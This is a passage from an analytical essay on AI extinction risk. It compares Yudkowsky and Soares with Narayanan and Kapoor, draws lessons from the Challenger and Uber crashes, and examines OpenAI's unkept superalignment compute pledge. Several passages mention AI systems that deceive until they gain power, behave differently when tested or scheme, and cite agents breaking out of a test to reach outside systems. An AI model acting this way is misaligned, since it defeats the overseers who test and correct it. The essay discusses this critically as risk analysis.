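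The number of developers isn't fixed either, and it grows as training gets cheaper. Only a few companies can currently train the most capable models, but each of them decides again with every new system, so the risk is higher than the top row of the table suggests. Three developers who each make one such decision a year for ten years make thirty decisions, and at 5 percent each the total is about 79 percent. The formula also assumes that no developer can stop the others. If the first to build a powerful and safe system could use it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one, only the decisions made before then would count. Bensinger notes that the character of particular executives matters here, because how readily they would put the world at risk might determine whether a careful project has eight months or twelve in which to act.

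If anything, the formula makes the companies look less dangerous than Yudkowsky and Soares think they are. They believe that building a superintelligence at all with current methods would be fatal, and several companies are trying to do so. On their premises, p is close to 1, so a single developer is enough to cause extinction. The calculation for fifty companies matters most to someone who thinks alignment is possible but easy to get wrong.

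### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the step from capability to power. They made part of the case in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which fraudulent emails are used to steal passwords. A phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. To make the model refuse to write phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails at all. The safety of an output depends on how it is used, so the main defences have to be outside the model, such as spam filters and lists of dangerous sites.

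The essay is persuasive about misuse, its declared subject. It allows some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and says its argument applies less strongly to failures such as accidents. A published reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agrees with much of the essay but holds that some interventions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between the two.

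The 2024 essay's argument depends on the model lacking the information to distinguish a fraudster from a marketing department. That doesn't apply to an agent pursuing a harmful aim of its own, because the aim is part of the system wherever it is used. Context still matters for misalignment, since it affects how much harm the agent can do, but the essay gives no reason to think that context matters more than the model. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a capable enough system changes its context.

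The 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute adds the missing account of how systems come to have power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations hand over important decisions slowly and in stages. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Their evidence comes from areas where mistakes can cause serious harm. They had collected about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One newer tool, built by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.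 Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because nobody could safely let them learn from their mistakes at full speed.

A deceptive system could defeat this kind of probation by behaving well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, because defenders can look inside the system, use other AI to check on it, and rely on further defences outside it. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. But astronomers can measure an asteroid without bringing it closer. Some of the uncertainty about superintelligence may last until somebody builds one, when it would be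 too late to learn, according to the sixth premise.

### Slow adoption and the evidence of 2026

The claim of slow adoption has held up fairly well for the economy at large. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson published *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), and Narayanan and Kapoor replied that month in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. By their account, he agreed with them about work: growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. Medicine has also been cautious. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor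 cite a survey in which about 12 percent of American doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Those figures are too old to be good evidence about 2026.

AI adoption has been faster in software. In a note from September 2026, Narayanan wrote that many companies and teams had reached the point where AI writes nearly all their code, which a year earlier had been only a hope or a fear. He stressed that companies still needed software engineers, that the pace of releases had risen only moderately, and that the benefit to users was unclear. Even if all of that is true, adoption was fast in the occupation that builds AI systems and maintains the networks that other systems run on.

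Average figures for doctors or for the whole workforce are the wrong measure here because they describe a typical organisation, while the formula for n developers concerns the least careful one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this for misuse. In their reply to Thompson, they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, so the argument about the labour market doesn't apply to misuse, and safety depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. An AI developer can also run its own newest model without going through that process.

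Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide, in AI as Normal Technology, restates their thesis that benefits and risks arise when someone deploys AI, not when someone develops it. Whether this is true depends heavily on what "deploys" means. If it means selling to customers, the claim is false, because an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems from a test in 2026. If it includes internal use and tests, the claim is close to true by definition, but much less reassuring. The constraints that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as malpractice law, device regulators and wary customers, operate in hospitals and on roads, and few of them apply to a developer's own computers.

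Speed may also be the wrong thing to argue about. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams observes that many people who work on AI safety hold views that each combine a direction with a speed. They expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, superintelligence to follow quickly, and the world to change very soon after that. Slow adoption is evidence mainly against the last of these. The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes no timetable and would not be refuted if all three came late. To refute it, Narayanan and Kapoor need their stronger claim, that people can keep power from a very capable system for as long as they choose.

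Narayanan's position on that claim has shifted slightly. The 2025 guide said that the thesis applied even if AI learned to improve itself, because the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, though a footnote acknowledged that the thesis was more likely to be wrong in that case. In his July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework was correct "unless and until" something broke the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. His September note is more specific, saying that people can stay in control while they remain involved at enough points in the work, and that a fully closed loop is "where this balance of agency can break". He thinks regulating such loops would be better than limiting computing power, but he still doubts that they would lead to superintelligence.

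This differs considerably from Yudkowsky and Soares's position, but it names a capability beyond which the usual social controls might fail and proposes that regulators act before it arrives. How close that capability is matters a good deal. According to the 2025 guide, the field was nowhere close to it. By September 2026, Axios listed the ability to speed up AI research among the year's great leaps. OpenAI said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening, but it considered the prospect close enough to need a policy.

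### The halt as a social process

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes an international agreement to halt the AI race. Governments would gather the most advanced chips in places that inspectors can monitor, outlaw research that makes AI more powerful, and be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. On the book's companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a company that feels forced to race should be begging world leaders to end the race. They are also suspicious of executives who cite China as their reason for racing, because they think anyone who believed that would at least have raised the idea of a treaty.

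These are all social processes: diplomacy, inspection, law and the threat of force. In one sense, then, Yudkowsky and Soares concede the point, since they believe that human choices will decide whether everyone dies and that different choices would save us. But they don't concede that the choices that matter are the ones made inside AI companies, or that the right choices are at all likely. In a discussion of his post, Bensinger said that humanity is almost certainly doomed unless it gets its act together on a massive scale. The two camps therefore disagree about who has to act, how early, and how far their actions must depart from the norm.

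The same formula applies when states make the decision instead of companies. Suppose five states could break the ban, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so in any year. Over fifty years that makes 250 chances, and the probability of at least one breach is 92 percent, the same as for fifty companies at 5 percent. But a treaty lets others step in. If inspectors catch and stop nine breaches in ten, the chance that one gets through falls to about 22 percent. Without a treaty, a careful company has no comparable way to stop a careless one. This advantage of states over companies depends entirely on how well the inspectors work.

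Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they could work. In their reply to Thompson, they write that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no such bottleneck for AI, because the techniques are well known and rival states can match the leading systems within months. Yudkowsky, however, grew somewhat more hopeful when someone pointed out to him that all advanced chips come from one supply chain, which depends on a single maker of lithography machines. He had thought that controlling AI chips would take cooperation on the scale of the Second World War, but now thought that the scale of the First might be enough.

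If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how fast capability spreads, a halt will be hard to enforce. But the number of developers able to make a fatal choice will also grow quickly, as Bensinger's argument requires. Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid that conclusion only by holding that a very capable system, used carelessly, would still lack the power to be fatal. Their whole position depends on this claim, which adoption figures can't establish.

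They also object in principle to what they call extraordinary interventions, which restrict people before any harm has been demonstrated, burden those who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypass normal government. The objection to burdening people who aren't directly responsible is strongest for misuse, where a ban restricts developers because of their customers' crimes. It hardly applies to a company whose own system escapes its control. The objection to acting before harm is demonstrated applies to a halt, and equally to Narayanan's proposal to regulate a closed loop of self-improvement before anyone has one.

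Under either plan, someone has to notice that a developer is close to the limit and persuade others to act on incomplete evidence, against the wishes of people heavily invested in going ahead. A state inspectorate would have its own budget, deadlines and superiors, and its staff could get used to small violations as easily as engineers do.

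## The Challenger launch and the Uber test-car death

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing seven people. Cold rubber seals in a booster rocket had let burning gas escape. NASA had known for years that gas was damaging those seals, but it kept flying the shuttle. According to Davies, in *Risk in the rules*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about nine years working out why. She attributed it to normalization of deviance, meaning that NASA's engineers had got used to small violations.

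### How damaged seals became normal

Each booster came in segments, and rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between them. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but engineers who took apart used boosters found that it had. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded in 1986 that the joint had a faulty design. Managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

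Vaughan wanted to know how each of those steps had made sense at the time. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the shuttle came back from every mission with something unexpected, so a damaged part wasn't alarming in itself. Warnings about the seals were also hard to interpret. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which convinced engineers that they had understood the cause and fixed it. When damage went beyond what they had come to accept, the circumstances looked too unusual to recur. Once damage was frequent, they took its regularity as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, one fix was a heat-resistant putty, which seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

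The shuttle's 24 flights without a loss were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 percent (0.99²⁴) by the engineers' estimate and nearly 100 percent by the managers'. Because a perfect record was likely under either estimate, it gave hardly any reason to prefer the managers' figure. It would take about 300 flights without a loss to rule out a risk of 1 in 100 with 95 percent confidence.

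NASA also had a schedule to keep, partly because Congress decided its funding every year. It halted flights for problems everyone saw as a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. But the seals were an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, and nobody halted flights to analyze them thoroughly.

NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four tiers, was open to all, and required engineers to defend their risk assessments before each launch. But the reviewers depended on the project engineers for information, and each tier passed the same analysis up to the next. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's division of work can obscure how serious a problem is from the people who could stop it, even when nobody conceals anything. NASA's internal safety staff could not run their own tests, and they depended for money and authority on the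 agency they were supposed to check.

Vaughan and the Presidential Commission disagree about what the people who decided to launch knew. The commission found that they were unaware of the recent trouble with the O-rings and of Thiokol's written advice not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12 degrees Celsius). It thought they would very probably have called off the launch had they known all the facts. Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the seals and their history, and that the important question is how they defined the risk. Both accounts may be partly right, since a manager can know that seals erode without knowing that engineers objected the night before. But the accounts imply different remedies, because requiring staff to report bad news upwards helps people who lack information much more than people who already know of a problem and share a belief that it is harmless.

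### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected the temperature to fall to 22°F (−5.5°C) overnight. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* counts 34 people at three sites on a conference call that evening to decide whether the cold mattered. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight, which had also had the worst leak of gas past a seal. But they had little data, and gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so they couldn't prove that cold was to blame.

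Allan McDonald of Thiokol told the Presidential Commission that NASA found the recommendation unacceptable and directed the company to reassess its data. Thiokol asked for time to confer privately. Its managers then reversed the recommendation, although its engineers still objected. The Commission was surprised to learn that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

In principle, a contractor had to show that a launch was safe, but the engineer Roger Boisjoly later testified that Thiokol's engineers had to show that night that it was unsafe. This reversed the burden of proof, so doubt about the cold seals, which would have stopped the launch under the usual rule, let it go ahead. The rule could change without anyone on the call proposing the change or even noticing it.

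Better evidence was available, but managers missed the effect of cold because they compared only the flights with damaged seals. The Presidential Commission later plotted seal damage against temperature for those flights, and the plot has no obvious pattern. Another of the Commission's plots includes the flights without damage. It shows that all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

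### Mistake or calculation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan found that the launch was a disastrous mistake but involved no misconduct. Her finding contradicts a simpler explanation, which scholars call the "amoral calculator" model, that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the model this way: decision-makers weigh the drawbacks and benefits of breaking a safety norm, and break it when the benefits are larger.

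Several facts support her. NASA had stopped flights for other faults, and its staff had followed the rules so closely that they believed they had done everything possible for safety. A calculated gamble also makes little sense, because losing a shuttle stopped all flights for more than two and a half years. A manager who cared only about the schedule and believed the engineers' warnings should have waited for a warmer day.

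Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, complained that Vaughan's emphasis on culture left out power. During the private discussion, a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and only managers took part in the final decision. The engineers who objected did not regard a launch in that cold as normal, but their superiors overruled them. Vaughan's account therefore explains the years of acceptance better than the decision on the night before the launch.

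NASA's loss of a second shuttle under different managers suggests that calculating managers were not to blame for the Challenger launch. After Challenger, NASA transferred or retired the managers responsible, rewrote its procedures and let engineers take part in every level of review. In February 2003 it lost Columbia after foam from the fuel tank struck a wing. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) recounts that foam had hit the shuttle on every mission. Managers refused engineers' request for satellite images of the damage.

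The commission had called for a safety office with direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office without that authority, and local safety offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. Budget decisions by the White House and Congress helped undo other reforms. The case suggests that social processes can be hard to change, since NASA had a public diagnosis and strong reasons to act on it, yet made much the same mistake 17 years later.

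### What the test car registered

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's computers logged the last seconds before the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of what the car detected with radar and with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

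| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
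| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency, with braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression over; alert to operator and start of a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 miles per hour, and braked only afterwards.

The sensors worked, but whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. The software also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to expect them and operators encountered them routinely.

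Emergency braking was unavailable because of two separate decisions. Volvo had built automatic braking into the car, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies feared that their radars, which used the same frequencies, would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Uber's software could also brake, but its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. They had it wait one second after detecting an emergency, without alerting the operator. After that, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the severity of an unavoidable impact.

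Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its own braking system turned on and ideal sensors. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

### From two operators to one

These decisions left the safety of the test to the person in the driver's seat. Uber had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, it switched to one operator, who did both jobs using a tablet. Uber told investigators that the tablet had simplified the recording and that the change let it run more cars.

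The operator that night was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards it, once for more than 26 seconds. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB called her inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time.

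Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When they did, usually after a reported infraction, they found many violations. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed the others. It had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Those duties fell to the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management.

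Nobody outside the company checked any of this. Arizona required no application for tests with a person in the car, and Uber submitted none. The federal road safety agency invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them.

The NTSB's official probable cause is the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It lists the contributing factors separately:

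- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators
- Uber's lack of adequate measures against complacency
- the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing

It attributes all of Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture.

Labeling one thing a probable cause and another a contributing factor doesn't measure how much each mattered. The operator's distraction was the last thing that could have gone differently, but Volvo's braking system would probably have saved the pedestrian if it had been active, and a second operator might have. These safeguards were also practical. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequencies, kept Volvo's braking on, returned to two operators and installed cameras that sounded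 an alert when a driver looked away.

The car could not reliably recognise a pedestrian, but it drove well enough that its operator stopped watching. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so a better system can weaken human supervision long before it can outwit anyone. But a more capable car would also have prevented this death. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The car that killed her repeatedly mistook her for something else, so the crash provides no evidence about the systems Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which plan better than their supervisors.

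### Four mechanisms and their limits

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that AI companies are drifting as NASA did. They draw four mechanisms from Challenger, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and find all four in AI development at once.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. At AI companies, this pressure comes from commercial competition and from the rivalry between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues say that it has shifted the burden of proof onto those who urge caution, as it did at NASA. Written rules often place the burden on those who want to proceed, as OpenAI's rule does for models at the "High" level. But NASA's reviews also required engineers to justify flying, so written rules are poor evidence of what happens under pressure.

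False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Barkett and colleagues argue that each AI release that passes its tests and causes no catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. They call the inference from past success to safety logically invalid, which is a little too strong. The 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger were evidence of safety, but weak evidence. The inference is weaker still for AI, because those flights used essentially the same design, while each new model can do things its predecessors could not. Barkett and colleagues see a particular danger in models that scheme, meaning they pursue hidden aims. They cite the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, as evidence that this concern is no longer hypothetical.

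Structural secrecy arises at AI companies because safety researchers, product teams and executives have different information and incentives. Researchers may document a dangerous behaviour but have no authority over the release. As evidence, Barkett and colleagues cite the safety staff who left several companies and said publicly that products were taking priority over safety.

The last mechanism, erosion of independent oversight, fits AI less well. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work that the aviation regulator nominally oversaw, after the two had built up trust over decades. AI companies similarly define, run and enforce their own safety tests. But erosion implies that oversight was once strong, and Barkett and colleagues describe AI governance as embryonic. Weak oversight is dangerous either way, but the remedy differs because AI has no earlier standard to restore.

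Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the comparison. A full record of this kind of drift exists only after a disaster, so their evidence is consistent with normalization but can't prove it. Staff departures and rewritten safety policies could also be signs of companies learning under difficult conditions. The failures they studied had physical traces, such as erosion that an engineer could measure, while it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning or just how the model works. AI developers also talk about their risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, although awareness may not help if incentives stay the same. Finally, they admit that they treat companies and states too much alike.

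They do propose a partial test. Changes to a company's safety policies that follow new information about safety suggest it is learning, while changes that follow competitors' moves and make the policies more permissive suggest it is drifting. Nobody has yet run this test systematically, but the revision histories are public. By this standard, OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework after a model reached outside systems looks more like learning than drift, provided the new rules turn out to be stricter.

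### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026) is named after "area under the curve", a common measure of a model's accuracy. Its central claim is that safety is a property of a whole system of people, machines, organisations and incentives, and that testing the model alone cannot establish it. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification.

Uber's software fits this description well. The sensors reported no fault, and the braking delay worked as engineers had intended. The delay would have been fairly harmless with an attentive driver, and even a distracted driver would have posed little danger if Volvo's automatic braking had been left on. Testing each part separately would not have revealed the danger of combining them.

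*Unsafe at any AUC* also rejects the framing of existential risk "from AI" because it says this draws attention away from real systems. That doesn't follow from its method, in which analysts define the losses they want to avoid and look for any route to them. Human extinction can be one of those losses. The method does have a weakness here, though. A sufficiently capable AI system might behave differently when it detects a test, so lessons from components that don't respond to inspection, such as O-rings, may not carry over to it.

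Those who warn of extinction have also considered this literature. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he wrote that year with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, lists organisational risk as one of four main sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, racing and rogue AI. They discuss Challenger and argue that a deadly accident could happen even without competitors or malicious users. Their remedies include a stronger safety culture, internal audits, outside attempts to find flaws, and several layers of defence.

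They illustrate the layers with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which a disaster happens only when holes in every slice line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* calls that model outdated because it assumes that failures are random. At Uber, one weak safety culture had weakened several layers. The same objection applies to multiplying averages in the survival stories.

### What a collection of disasters cannot show

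Barkett and colleagues say their cases establish how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. But they also conclude that AI companies may be "structurally predisposed to drift toward failure", which sounds like a claim about likelihood.

Suppose 1,000 organisations run hazardous technology, ten of them have a disaster, and all ten showed the four mechanisms beforehand. If 900 of the thousand show the mechanisms, an organisation that does has a 1.1 percent chance of disaster, barely above the average of 1 percent. If only 50 show them, the chance is 20 percent. Someone who studies only the ten disasters can't tell these two cases apart. Managers made the same mistake with the seals when they compared only the flights with damage.

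Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it examined, including aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and rail. They take this as a sign that the problem is built into organisations that manage risk under competitive pressure. The review's finding also suggests that the true number is closer to 900 than to 50, which would make the mechanisms poor predictors of disaster. They could still be worth removing, because a 1 percent chance of killing everyone would be a thousand times the bridge engineers' limit for a serious structural failure.

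A better comparison holds the technology and the hazard roughly constant. In March 2011 the same tsunami hit two Japanese nuclear plants, Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre but shut down safely, largely because its owner had built it on higher ground. This is good evidence that an organisation's choices can decide the outcome, although two plants are too few to establish how often they do.

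### Organisations with few accidents

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with unusually few accidents. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described one of them, the American aircraft carrier, in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Young crews with constant turnover land jets on a short, crowded deck. Several people check each critical step, and authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem. Any sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing, whatever his rank, without first having to prove it. Researchers retell the story of a seaman who reported losing a tool on the deck. His commanders sent the incoming aircraft elsewhere until the crew found it, and they formally commended him the next day.

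This research shows that production pressure doesn't always win. But the researchers chose organisations that had succeeded, which is the same selection problem in reverse. A researcher looking for reliable organisations a week before the Challenger launch could reasonably have picked NASA, which had flown 24 safe flights and held adversarial reviews. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view on American nuclear weapons. They had never caused an accidental war, but he documented a long series of near misses.

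Carriers also have advantages that AI companies lack. Their technology changes slowly and their crews understand it well. The navy could learn from its many failures, too. In the mid-1950s it was losing hundreds of aircraft a year. An organisation can't become reliable this way if it doesn't survive its first serious accident.

Perrow thought that no culture would be good enough to make some technologies safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he described systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, failures combine in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Operators need freedom to improvise when a system is complex, but tight coupling requires strict central control, and Perrow doubted that an organisation could provide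 both. Extra safety devices may reduce some risks, but they add complexity.

Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often such accidents will happen, which makes it hard to refute. It also applies to fewer disasters than people sometimes assume. Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident, since engineers had identified the faulty part and warned about it. Three Mile Island was his main example, but Barkett and colleagues find normalization of deviance there too, so the accident can't be used to settle whether culture or design was to blame.

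Advanced AI agents seem to have both of Perrow's properties. Nobody fully understands how the models work, and agents connected to networks can act faster than people can review their actions. Perrow advised abandoning the worst such systems, including nuclear power stations and nuclear weapons. If he was right, the study of accidents supports a halt like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want, even if no AI system ever develops goals of its own.

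## OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety

NASA's local safety offices got their money from the activities they were supposed to check. Safety researchers at an AI company depend in a similar way on computing power, or compute. They need the same chips that their colleagues use to train new models and serve customers, and executives decide who gets them. In July 2023 OpenAI made a public promise about how it would allocate some of its compute.

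### The wording

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would look for ways to control superintelligence. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that nobody yet knew how to control it. Existing techniques relied on human supervision, which would fail with systems that people couldn't understand. The team gave itself four years to solve the problem. It planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to have it work on the rest.

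Over the next four years, OpenAI wrote, it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to working out how to align superintelligence. Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

How much compute OpenAI promised depends on how one reads the sentence. The words "secured to date" fixed the amount in July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more chips. In an invented example, the company uses 100 units of compute in the first year and doubles its use each year, reaching 800 units in the fourth. A fifth of the 2023 chips, set aside for all four years, would provide 20 units a year, which is 20 percent of the first year's compute but only 2.5 percent of the fourth year's. If OpenAI instead meant a fifth of one year's compute,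 spread over four years, safety research would get 5 units a year, or about 0.6 percent of the fourth year's compute.

The sentence contains no schedule either. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could provide very little compute until the final year and still keep its promise. It is also unclear who was to receive the compute. In the announcement's opening lines, OpenAI promises it to "this effort" right after introducing the new team, but later says it expects many teams to contribute. OpenAI does distinguish this research from its existing work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT.

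### Refused requests and the end of the team

Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the team's work for the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said the team never received anything close to a fifth of the compute. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far below the promised level. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but senior staff routinely refused the team's requests. Vice president of research Bob McGrew delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

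Nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The team still published some research, including a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But the source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

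Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case Sutskever's absence can't fully explain it. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. All the sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, but Leike made much the same complaint under his own name.

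He resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his posts, in which he said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", he wrote. He also wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next models, including security, monitoring and the effects on society. In his parting message to employees, reported by Goldman (2024), he said he was counting on them to bring about the cultural change the company needed.

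OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model, and that they were willing to delay releases until models met the company's safety bar. They emphasized testing the models under development over theories about controlling much later ones, and did not address the complaint about compute.

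The reorganisation may not have been a mistake. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (The Information), Holmes contrasted the new arrangement with keeping safety researchers isolated, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that it would give safety enough priority. Researchers who work beside the people training a model may find problems sooner. But once safety researchers no longer have their own computing budget, outsiders have no figure to compare with the promised 20 percent.

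More researchers left that summer. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight who left besides Sutskever and Leike, including another cofounder, John Schulman. These departures don't show how many people remained or how many OpenAI had hired, but the company had lost much of its experience in this research.

### A promise that changed as people repeated it

Later in 2024, a group of American senators asked OpenAI in a letter, available from the Office of Senator Schatz, what it was doing to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to "research on AI safety", or, if it was not giving that much, what percentage it was giving. Their wording left out the pledge's 2023 baseline and its restriction to superintelligence. OpenAI answered that it would keep its promise, and Altman wrote on 1 August that it had committed "at least 20%" of its computing resources to safety efforts "across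 the entire company", NDTV reported.

Read literally, Altman's version is more generous in one respect, because a fifth of all compute grows with the company. But it is also much easier to meet, since it could include ChatGPT filters and any other work that could reasonably be called safety. The 2023 announcement supports the company's claim that other teams would share the compute, but not the counting of product safety, because the compute was for superintelligence alignment.

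If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI didn't give the team the compute its members had reason to expect. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its written promise, and will be until at least July 2027. Even then, outsiders will need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and which projects it has counted toward the promise since then.

Executives could easily have set a schedule, stated the promise in chip-hours, or granted more of the team's requests. AI systems' capabilities contributed little directly to the outcome, since no system did any harm here. If the team had received all the compute, it might have made faster progress, but there is no evidence that a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute would have been enough to solve alignment.

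### Why a developer might cut safety

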